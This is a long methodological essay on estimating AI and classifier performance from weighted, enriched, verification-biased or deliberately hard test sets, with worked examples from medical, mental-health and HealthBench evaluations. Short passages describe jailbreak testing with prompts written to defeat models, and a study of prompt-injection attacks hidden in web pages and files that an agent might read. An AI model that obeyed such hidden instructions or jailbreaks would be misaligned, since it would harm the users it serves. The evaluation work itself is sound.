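The weighted totals are Horvitz–Thompson estimates. Wadekar and Reiter (2023), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, show that each total is right on average over repeated draws, and that ratios of these totals, such as recall, approach the true value as the sample grows. They treated 116,761 respondents to a US drug-use survey as the whole population and drew 10,000 of them 500 times. Each draw took about one in four of the people over 65 and one in 17 of those aged 18 to 25. They trained classifiers on four fifths of each draw to predict illicit drug use and tested them on the rest. Unweighted scores could misrepresent a classifier's performance on the whole population, and weighting corrected for this. Testing on a fifth of each draw multiplies every weight by five, which doesn't change the ratios.

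*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) allows the same comparison for medical AI. The Swedish study used every screening exam from 2017, 867 with cancer and 40,022 without, and an enriched set with the same 867 cancers but only 4,334 of the healthy exams. Each healthy exam in the enriched set therefore has a weight of about 9.2. After weighting, the scores of three AI systems on the enriched set were very close to those on the full year, with about an eighth of the exams. Cutting the healthy exams to one per cancer gave similar estimates with wider intervals.

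Weights can differ from case to case within the same group. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested a breast-cancer risk model on sets that matched each woman who developed cancer with others who were still cancer-free at that time. Someone who stays in the study longer has more chances to be selected as a control and so needs a smaller weight. Observed cancers were 1.69 times the number predicted in the full cohort, 18.4 times in the unweighted enriched sets and 1.68 times in the weighted ones. The C-index, a relative of AUROC that measures how well the model ranks women by risk, was 0.65 in the full cohort, 0.61 without weights and 0.65 with them.

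In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026), three language models translated 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Metzger ranked the 46,479 translations by a rough risk score. A panel of three stronger models then checked a sample of 3,000, including the 500 with the highest scores, for major errors.

| Position by risk score | Translations | Sampled | Weight | Major errors in sample | Estimated major errors in all |
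|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 500 | 1 | 140 | 140 |
| Rest of the top fifth | 8,796 | 500 | 17.6 | 23 | 405 |
| Second fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 18.6 | 17 | 316 |
| Third fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 18.6 | 7 | 130 |
| Fourth fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 18.6 | 11 | 205 |
| Bottom fifth | 9,295 | 500 | 18.6 | 9 | 167 |

The rate of major errors is 6.9% in the sample and 2.9% after weighting. Recall falls by more percentage points. A scholar who reviewed the top fifth of the ranking would catch 163 of the 207 major errors in the sample, or 79%, but the weighted estimate is 40%, which is the figure Metzger reports. The paper's most prominent result is for a better detector, in which strong models score each translation directly. Reviewing the riskiest tenth by that score caught 81.6% of the major errors, but this figure is unweighted (169 of the same 207 errors), so it probably overstates what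 the detector would catch in the full collection.

### What the weights cost

Weighting removes the bias from enrichment but makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted cases can determine the result. In the hospital example, the system caught one of the two low-risk positives. Each of these two records, out of 600, moves weighted recall by 16 points, so recall would have been 93% if the system had caught both and 60% if it had missed both.

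The usual summary of this cost is the effective sample size, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of cases. For the 102 positives in the example, it is 1,490² ÷ 130,050, or about 17. The whole sample of 600 has an effective size of 416, but using that figure would overstate how reliable the recall estimate is, because recall depends only on the positives.

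Even 17 is too optimistic here. Kish's formula uses only the weights, and the actual error also depends on where the misses are. A better approximation of the variance of recall is

$$\text{Var}(R) \approx \frac{\sum w_i^2\,(c_i - R)^2}{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}$$

where the sums run over the positives and $c_i$ is 1 if the system caught case $i$ and 0 if it missed it. The standard error comes to 13 percentage points, about what 10 randomly chosen positives would give. The single missed low-risk record accounts for 89% of the variance, and the ten missed high-risk records together for about 1.5%.

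Evaluators often get the interval from a bootstrap instead. Each round should copy the original sampling by redrawing, with replacement, 200 records from the high-risk sample and 400 from the low-risk one, then recalculating the weighted score. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) used this kind of stratified bootstrap, with the same numbers of cancers and healthy exams in each of 10,000 rounds. If several cases come from one person, the rounds should redraw people rather than individual cases. *TriDrive* (2026), a study of software that monitors drivers, redrew whole drivers 2,000 times and used the same events for every system, which makes comparisons more precise.

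For the hospital example, a stratified bootstrap gives an interval for recall of about 52% to 96%. In 37% of the rounds, the missed low-risk record does not appear and recall rises to around 90%. This wide interval fairly describes the evidence, but it rests on only two low-risk positives. Finding 2 positives in 400 records is compatible with about 60 to 1,760 positives among the 98,000.

More high-risk records would hardly reduce the standard error. Drawing 4,000 low-risk records instead of 400 would cut their weight to 24.5 and should find about 20 positives, reducing the standard error to about 5 points. That is a lot of labeling for a stratum where one record in 200 is positive, so finding a better risk rule usually takes less work.

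When all the positives are already known, the evaluator can keep every one, as Schurz and colleagues did. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) does this for a benchmark on detecting money laundering, keeping all the illicit transactions in the test data and sampling only the legitimate ones. Every positive then has a weight of 1, so recall is the same as on the full data, and only precision and F1 have sampling error. The benchmark uses the smallest of 12 sample sizes at which the weighted scores stayed within 5 points of the full-data scores, averaged over 50 draws.

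Evaluators who don't know in advance which cases are positive can replace the two strata with a chance of selection that rises smoothly with a risk score. Pinterest does this every day to estimate the share of views that go to posts that break its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models, plus a small constant so that every post can be selected. A language model then labels the sampled posts, and the estimate weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. With the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

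Oversampling can also go too far. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to different powers:

| Power of the risk score | Effect on the confidence interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% narrower than with no risk score | |
| 2 | About 15% narrower again | 8% of the sample |
| 4 | 2.9 times as wide as at power 1 | About 1% of the sample |

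At the fourth power, the sampler almost never picks a low-scoring post, so any violation among those it does pick gets a very large weight. Dobi and colleagues recommend the weakest oversampling that finds enough positives. They also flag any day on which a few heavily weighted positives dominate the estimate, and have experts review those posts before accepting a sudden rise. A hospital could similarly have a second doctor check the two low-risk positives in the example.

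### Sampling by the system's own output

Labels can be so expensive that an evaluator checks most of the cases the system flagged and only a few of the rest. Hospitals often do this without planning to, since doctors biopsy patients with abnormal scans and send most of the others home. This selective checking causes an error called verification bias. Here the system's output defines the strata, so flagged and unflagged cases get different weights.

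Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for verification bias in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with 500 people who have a scan for cancer.

| | People | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

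Among the people who had a biopsy, recall is 50 of 55, or 91%, and specificity is 35 of 60, or 58%. The correction assumes that people with the same scan result have the same cancer rate whether or not they had a biopsy. It lowers recall to 67 of 117, or 57%, and raises specificity to 350 of 383, or 91%. Precision stays at 67% because it depends only on people with abnormal scans.

This is the same as weighting each biopsied person by 100/75 or 400/40, and it has the same weakness, because each cancer found after a normal scan counts as 10. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%.

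The correction is least reliable for good systems, because they miss few cases. In a study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer, 122 of the 435 women had the reference examination, and the corrected recall was 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have lowered it to 70%. A bootstrap doesn't reveal the problem, since redrawing from a sample with no misses never produces a miss. In their simulations of 5,000 people with 10% verified, the corrected AUROC averaged 0.758, close to the true 0.750. But the middle 95% of runs ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, and nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

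When the sample contains no misses, it is better to set an upper limit on the proportion of unflagged cases that are misses and calculate recall from that. By the rule of three, finding no cancers in 40 biopsies gives an upper limit of 7.5%, or 30 cancers among the 400 people with normal scans. Recall could then be as low as 69%.

The correction also depends on why the unflagged cases were checked. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compares several methods, including Begg and Greenes' method and inverse-probability weighting. All of them assume that, once the test result is known, the decision to verify has nothing to do with whether the person is ill. Doctors are likely to break this assumption, because they biopsy people with normal scans when something else worries them. If that happened in the example and only 1%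 of the other 360 people had cancer, there would be about 9 missed cancers instead of 50, and recall would be 89%. If doctors relied on several tests, the correction can use them all, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three screening tests.

An evaluator who picks the unflagged cases with a random number generator satisfies the assumption by design. The number to pick depends on how rare misses are. If 1% of unflagged cases are misses, the evaluator needs to label about 1,000 of them to find ten.

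### A medication review system in the NHS

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, combined several of these designs. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, the health records of patients in north-west England and asked whether anything about each patient's medicines needed intervention. The records contained coded diagnoses, prescriptions and events but no doctors' notes. One clinician with expertise in medication safety then judged each answer.

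They chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000, in three arms of 100:

- Patients who met at least one of ten prescribing safety indicators, such as taking a beta-blocker despite having asthma. There were 8,326 of them, and the draw spread the 100 across all ten indicators.
- Patients who met no indicator but resembled the first arm in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their doctor.
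- Patients who met no indicator, drawn without regard to complexity. The researchers ran the system on a larger group and randomly picked 50 patients it had flagged and 50 it had not.

They excluded 23 patients because of poor data, which left 277. The clinician found a problem in 206 of them, and the system had flagged all 206. It had also flagged 12 of the 71 patients without a problem. That gives a recall of 100%, a specificity of 83.1% and a precision of 94.5%.

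The base rate in these 277 patients is 74%, far from that of ordinary practice, so Normand and colleagues used the third arm to estimate performance in the population. The system had flagged 51 of the 95 remaining patients in that arm, and the clinician agreed with 46 of those flags. The clinician found no problems in the other 44 patients. In the larger group, the system had flagged 46.3% of patients. Per 1,000 patients, that is 463 flags, about 418 of them correct, and 537 unflagged patients, all correctly unflagged on this evidence. The estimated base rate is 41.5%, the specificity 92.3% and the precision 90.2%.

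Precision is 46 of 51 with or without the weights. Reweighting changed only the specificity, which is 89.8% in the raw counts, and the base rate, which is 48%.

Precision fell surprisingly little, from 94.5% to 90.2%, when the base rate fell from 74% to 41.5%. Putting the headline 100% recall and 83.1% specificity into the precision formula with the new base rate gives about 81%, which implies nearly twice the actual share of false flags. Subtracting the third arm from the totals shows why that estimate is too low.

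| | Two complexity-selected arms | Third arm |
|---|---|---|
| Problem present, flagged | 160 | 46 |
| Problem present, not flagged | 0 | 0 |
| No problem, flagged | 7 | 5 |
| No problem, not flagged | 15 | 44 |
| Specificity | 68% | 92.3% after reweighting |

Specificity was only 15 of 22 among the complicated patients, presumably because a patient on many medicines gives the system more to flag even when nothing needs to change. The enriched set had too many patients with problems, which raised precision, but its patients without problems were too hard to classify, which partly offset the increase. The interval around 15 of 22 is wide (45% to 86%), but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the arms (p = 0.04, Fisher's exact test on the raw counts).

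The recall of 100% is much less certain than its reported interval suggests. Normand and colleagues give an interval of 98.2% to 100%, based on the system catching all 206 problems in the enriched set. But population recall depends mostly on the unflagged patients, and the third arm included only 44 of them. Even with no missed problems among those 44, nearly 7% of unflagged patients could have one. Since 53.6% of patients go unflagged, recall could be as low as 92% with a one-sided limit or 91% with a two-sided limit. In the test set of 200,000, almost 7,000 patients could have a problem the system missed. Each of the 44 stands for about 2,300 patients, so if the clinician had found one missed problem among them, the recall estimate would have dropped from 100% to 97%.

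The population in these estimates also leaves out the 4.2% of patients who met a safety indicator. Including them would change the averages only slightly. The clinician found some problem in 71 of the 73 patients reviewed for a valid indicator, so adding the whole group back at that rate would raise the base rate from 41.5% to about 44%. But these are the patients at the highest known risk, so a population estimate for a safety tool should include them, and the first arm supplied the data to do so. However, two of the ten indicators turned out to have programming errors. Only 3,984 patients met one of the other eight, so more than half of the group was excluded without a valid reason.

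A larger doubt is that the clinician judged each patient while looking at the system's answer, and people tend to agree with answers they have seen. Normand and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by running the system ten times on each patient. It flagged initially flagged patients again 96.4% of the time, but left initially unflagged patients unflagged only 62.9% of the time. From these rates they calculated that the system should agree with the clinician's labels in about 87.8% of cases, but it agreed in 95.7%. They treat the 7.9-point difference as the minimum effect of seeing the answers. The 90.2% precision and 100% recall would probably both be lower against labels from a clinician who worked independently.

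The reruns also cast doubt on the weights. If the same rates held in the general population, a second run would flag about 65% of patients instead of 46.3%. The flagging rate determines how much each stratum counts, so the estimated base rate, specificity and recall all depend on a number that may change between runs. Patients moving between the flagged and unflagged groups may also explain why the third arm contains 51 flagged patients instead of the planned 50. An evaluator who samples by a language model's output should save the run that defined the strata and measure the flagging rate over several runs.

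For ordinary patients, 90.2% is a better estimate than 94.5% or 81%, as long as the clinician's judgments hold up. It comes from 51 flagged patients and has an interval of 79% to 97%. A flag counted as correct if the patient had any problem that needed intervention. In the enriched set, the system got every issue and the proposed intervention right for only 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%. The researchers found that the system performed worse for patients on more medicines, so that share could be higher in ordinary practice.

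### Weights, the formula or neither

Weighting is the best choice when every case in the source population had a known, nonzero chance of selection and the system will be used on that same population. It corrects both the base rate and the case mix, as far as the strata capture the differences between the sample and the population.

If the evaluator sampled at random within the positives and within the negatives, weighting gives the same precision as the precision formula. All positives then have one weight and all negatives have another, so weighting doesn't change recall or specificity. The formula is more convenient in that case, and it is the only option for a reader who has a published recall and specificity but no case-level data.

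The weights and the formula can also be used together when a system moves to a new site. The hospital in the worked example has a weighted recall of 77% and a weighted false-positive rate of 2.2%. For a clinic with a base rate of 3%, the formula then gives a precision of 52%. If the clinic knows how many of its records are high-risk, recalculating the weights from its own stratum sizes is better. If it has 4,000 high-risk records in 100,000, instead of the hospital's 2,000, the weights become 20 and 240. Compared with the hospital, recall rises to 82% and precision to 47%. This still assumes that high-risk records at the clinic resemble those at the hospital.

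Neither method can fill in cases that the sample left out. *TriDrive* therefore reports its coverage and notes that reweighting does not correct for groups with no sampled cases. Schurz and colleagues deliberately built an extreme example, a set with cancers from GE mammography machines and healthy exams from Philips machines. Using this set to choose the threshold raised the false-positive rate on the representative data by 59% to 137%, depending on the AI system. Reweighting could not have corrected this, because the set had no healthy GE exams.

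If a set contains every kind of case but nobody recorded how they were selected, the evaluator can estimate the weights by comparing the labeled cases with a large unlabeled sample from real use. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) does this for sound recordings, where people can label only a small part of many hours of audio. Estimated weights can correct only for differences in the features being compared, such as age or the number of medicines, so they can't correct for a doctor having picked the most memorable patients. For a set chosen that way, the evaluator should report recall and the false-positive rate for each group, with the number of cases, and leave out the overall precision.

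## Interpreting sets of hard, adversarial or invented cases

Some test sets, such as those made up of invented patients, have no sampling weights to recover. The same is true of prompts from a red-teamer, someone who tries to provoke failures, who tries forty wordings and keeps the one that worked. If a developer keeps only the conversations its models handled badly, the set does have a source population, but the conversations they handled well had no chance of selection, so weighting cannot account for a new model's failures on them.

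A single failure on an invented case proves that the system can fail in that way. Running two versions of a system on the same fixed items shows whether a change helped on those items. Neither finding depends on a base rate. But scores on these sets don't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use, or how often people come to harm.

### OpenAI's difficult conversations

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to improve its answers to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on the Production Benchmarks, difficult test sets that OpenAI builds from its models' weak answers. The table gives the share of responses that broke OpenAI's policies.

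| Set | August | October | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |

The 6.7% failure rate comes from conversations chosen for being difficult, so multiplying it by the number of people at risk does not show how many get an unsafe answer. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that roughly 1.2 million users a week indicate a suicide plan or intent. Multiplying that by 6.7% would give about 80,000 people a week. If the model fails a tenth as often in ordinary conversations with people at risk, the number is 8,000. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

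The reductions are better evidence than the rates, but they can be inflated when a set is built from a model's own failures. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to any of 1,000 similar prompts 20% of the time, at random. An evaluator runs it once and keeps the 200 prompts it failed. On a second run the same model will fail about 40 of them, so its score rises from 0% to 80% with no change to the model. This effect probably didn't change OpenAI's August figures much, at least for the first set. The company ran the August model on the two new sets after the fact, and the model still failed 73% of the conversations about delusions and mania. Most of those failures were therefore persistent, and the drop to 7% is a real improvement on conversations of that kind.

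The problem is worse in another OpenAI test, which uses ChatGPT conversations that users flagged for factual errors. One of its two measures checks whether a new model repeats the error the user flagged. The flagged answer contains that error by definition, so almost any later run, even by the same model, will look like an improvement.

Hard sets also become less useful as models improve. In OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, the fast version of the model scored 99.5% on the mental health set, which leaves almost no room to detect further improvement. The slower "thinking" version scored 91.5%, up from 68.4% for its predecessor.

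### HealthBench and its hard subset

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, each with criteria that physicians wrote, and a response gains points for useful content and loses them for harmful content. OpenAI released it with two variants. HealthBench Consensus keeps only the criteria that at least two physicians validated. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 especially difficult cases where most models still failed, according to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

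OpenAI published scores on all three for the same seven models in 2025. The last column is calculated from the others and gives each model's average score on the 4,000 conversations outside the Hard set.

| Model (2025 scores) | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Other 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 40 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 | 50 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 | 58 |
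| GPT-5 main | 54.3 | 25.5 | 94.3 | 62 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 | 67 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 64.1 | 40.3 | 96.5 | 70 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 | 72 |

The same GPT-5 model scored 96, 67 or 46 depending on which cases and criteria were used. None of these scores is the share of patients who would get a good answer. GPT-4o's zero doesn't mean that all its answers were worthless, since penalties can cancel out points. HealthBench also reports negative averages as zero, so the actual average may have been below zero.

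The models rank in the same order on HealthBench and on the Hard set, which is some evidence that the hard cases measure the same ability. But GPT-5 thinking beat o3 by 15 points on the Hard set and by about 6 on the other 4,000 conversations. Selection may explain part of this difference. HealthBench came out after o3 and before GPT-5, so o3's failures, but not GPT-5's, could have influenced which cases counted as hard. GPT-5 may also be better at difficult cases, and the published scores are not enough to separate the two effects.

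OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has figures from September 2026, now adjusted for the length of the answers.

| Model (2026 scores, length-adjusted) | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.8 | 32.0 | 95.1 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.0 | 32.7 | 95.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 | 60.5 |
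| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

GPT-6 Astra scores 36.6 on the Hard set, against 46.2 for GPT-5 a year earlier, but this is probably because its answers are shorter, not because it is worse at health questions. Long answers tend to meet more criteria, and OpenAI now deducts 3.92 points on the Hard set for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Astra's answers there average about 1,700 characters, and it scored 34.2 before the adjustment. At OpenAI's rate, the 12-point gap between that unadjusted score and GPT-5's corresponds to about 1,500 characters, and the equivalent gap on the full HealthBench corresponds to about 1,700. Both gaps would make sense if GPT-5's answers were roughly twice as long as Astra's. Changes to the grading could also have contributed, and OpenAI cautions generally that scores published at different launches may not match.

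The five models in the second table are within 0.5 points of each other on Consensus, 2.5 on HealthBench, 5.1 on Hard and 12.9 on HealthBench Professional, a newer and harder test. OpenAI believes that its best models are approaching a noise ceiling on HealthBench. At that ceiling, most of the lost points come from disagreements in the criteria and the grading, so better answers hardly raise the score. A score of 58 there would not mean that 42% of the model's advice is bad.

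### Choosing the cases that one model fails

An example can make the suspicion about o3 precise. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts. Models A and B each always fail their own fixed set of 500, and the two sets share 100 prompts. Model C is worse and fails 1,000, spread evenly over all the prompts. An evaluator could build a hard set from these prompts in several ways.

| Test set | Prompts | Model A | Model B | Model C |
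|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 10,000 | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Those A failed | 500 | 0% | 80% | 90% |
| Those A or B failed | 900 | 44% | 44% | 90% |
| Those both failed | 100 | 0% | 0% | 90% |

C is the worst model but scores highest on every hard set because none of the sets were built from its failures. In practice the distortion is smaller, though in the same direction, because a prompt that one model fails on is more likely to make the others fail too. Including both A's and B's failures makes the comparison between them fair but doesn't correct the comparison with C.

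For the same reason, a newly released model has an advantage on any older hard set, and loses it when someone builds a new set from that model's failures. An evaluator can avoid this by judging difficulty with models outside the comparison, or by asking experts to judge it without seeing any model's answers. If neither is possible, it helps to also score all the models on a random sample of the prompts.

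Jailbreak tests have the same bias. OpenAI tests its models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. It had other AI systems write these prompts, with instructions to defeat its GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says was expected because the prompts targeted earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognize familiar attacks. This is a good check on Astra's training, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

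The success rate of an attack also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The security company Gray Swan tested models against 1,810 curated attacks hidden in web pages, files and other material an AI agent might read. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^n$, which gives a $p$ of about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. Astra's result could therefore be reported as 8.5% or 0.6%, and either figure is hard to use without the number of attempts. Neither is a rate of harm, because real attackers differ in persistence and nobody knows how many there are.

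### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026 to test models on the work of clinicians, combines all the kinds of selection discussed so far. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review on a medical education site, OpenAI reduced 15,079 candidate examples to 525. Physicians wrote each conversation and its scoring criteria and rated it on a seven-point scale, and other physicians reviewed it in two further rounds. OpenAI then sampled so that difficult cases were about 3.5 times as frequent as among the candidates. About a third of the final tasks came from red teaming, in which physicians deliberately looked for errors. The rest are physicians' ordinary clinical, academic and research questions, which OpenAI calls good-faith use.

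The good-faith part could in principle be reweighted. ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot based on GPT-5.4, scored 69.0 on typical good-faith cases. If it scored 45 on difficult ones, and these made up 10% of the candidates and 35% of the test, it would average about 61 on the test and about 67 on the candidates. The red-teaming third has no natural frequency to reweight to, because how often a physician provokes an error depends on how hard the physician tries. A single average over all 525 tasks mixes the two parts, so the good-faith score alone is a better guide to ordinary use.

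OpenAI also compared the chatbot with physicians of the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI help.

| Type of task | ChatGPT for Clinicians | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Care consultation | 51.0 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 56.3 |

OpenMFM points out that the difficulty ratings were based on how OpenAI's own models performed. This puts those models at a disadvantage against other companies' models, as it did model A in the example, and should also do so against the physicians, whose answers did not influence the selection. The chatbot's lead is therefore more convincing than if OpenAI had chosen cases that physicians found hard.

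The selection of difficult cases matters more when comparing the chatbot with physicians. On typical good-faith cases the chatbot scored 69.0 and the physicians 55.7, but on difficult ones there was no significant difference (p = 0.60). The difficult cases were chosen because OpenAI's models did badly on them, and a lead will usually shrink on cases chosen that way, so the result doesn't show that physicians catch up when medicine gets difficult.

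HealthBench Professional seems to measure something real. OpenAI reports that gains on it predicted gains on other held-out tests much better than gains on the older HealthBench did. But this is OpenAI's judgment of its own benchmark, and the company has not published the comparison.

OpenAI also has evidence from ordinary use. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for possible factual errors in real health conversations. Over two months, the share of responses with at least one flagged issue fell by 71%. OpenAI does not give the share itself, so the number of bad answers is unknown. If the monitors' false-positive rate stayed the same, their false alarms can't have fallen much, so false alarms made up at most about 29% of the original flags. Most of the original flags were therefore probably correct.

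### Invented people in crisis

OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users, or about one in a thousand, indicate a suicide plan or intent in a given week. Because such users are rare, evaluators tend to invent them.

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Spring Health, a mental health care company, developed it and employs most of the researchers on the study by Bentley and colleagues. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles and assigned each a level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and a style of disclosure, from vague to open. Bentley and colleagues had each of three language models play all ten users with each of three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), which produced 90 conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed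 the risk and whether it guided the user to human help.

The study's purpose was to check the scoring. The clinicians agreed well with one another (0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model using the same criteria agreed with their consensus about as well (0.81). This makes VERA-MH a reasonable tool for comparing chatbots on these ten users, but doesn't show that they are representative. The clinicians gave mixed ratings of how realistic the users were and how well the conversations showed the intended levels of risk and openness. Evaluators who want results by risk level should probably use the level the clinicians saw in the conversation, not the one in the profile.

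Ninety conversations is also less evidence than it seems. Each chatbot had 30, made up of the same ten users played three times each. A chatbot that did nothing harmful in any of them could still have a failure rate of up to 10%, or up to 26% if only the ten users count as independent cases.

Small changes to an invented user can greatly change the result. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 with 2,550 scripted conversations. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements about suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply 99.7% of the time. The scripted user then declined the help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through nearly all ten. The two would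 have scored as equally safe on a test that ended after the first reply.

Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that the higher number isn't necessarily better. Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked whether the user was safe after the subject changed, while the Claude models asked in nearly every reply during the refusals. The script also doesn't measure how often real people refuse or what words they use. Every scripted user declined in the same set phrases and had no age, history or circumstances.

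A few days before that study appeared, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often failing to refer users to resources. This finding and the 99.7% would contradict each other if both were general failure rates, but they need not conflict, because they come from two different sets of invented conversations.

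Evaluators can make invented users more realistic by drawing on data about real ones. In 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions, using anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Realistic users make it more likely that a failure in the test would also happen in use, but evaluators can't estimate how often it would happen unless the company also shares how common each kind of conversation is.

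Scores also depend on whether evaluators count messages or conversations. OpenAI now tests its models against simulated users who react to each reply, and it reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. If 99% of messages comply and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one violation. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the share of affected conversations lower. Evaluators should report both the share of messages that comply and the share of conversations that contain a violation.

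Crisis sets also leave out most of what people discuss. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies, leaving a gap in understanding how models handle everyday stress or a difficult relationship. A chatbot that treats every sad message as an emergency could score very well on a set where every user is in danger. VERA-MH partly guards against this by including users with no risk and counting false alarms as a fault, though a set of ten people can't contain many such users.

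### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues started testing whether it sends people to the right level of care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they used 60 patient descriptions (vignettes) written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine. Three physicians assigned each vignette to one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each vignette, for a total of 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the text contained a misleading cue about how serious the problem was.

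The system did best on the middle levels. It sent patients to too low a level of care in 51.6% of responses to emergencies. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it sent 65% of non-urgent cases to too high a level.

In the published peer reviews, one reviewer noticed that only four of the clear-cut vignettes were emergencies. Four vignettes in 16 versions make 64 responses, so the 51.6% failure rate is 33 failures out of 64. If these were independent cases, the confidence interval would be about 40% to 63%. But the same reviewer pointed out that the variations hardly changed the system's answers, so the 16 versions are closer to one case asked 16 times. For two failures in four independent cases, the exact interval is 7% to 93%. The four vignettes also covered only two conditions, asthma and diabetic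 ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and most of the failures were in asthma.

Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by testing four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. By the reviewer's account, the system did quite well on these. If all 128 new responses were right, the failure rate across all the emergencies would fall from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). The rate depends on which emergencies the researchers chose to write, and four more asthma vignettes might instead have pushed it well above 52%.

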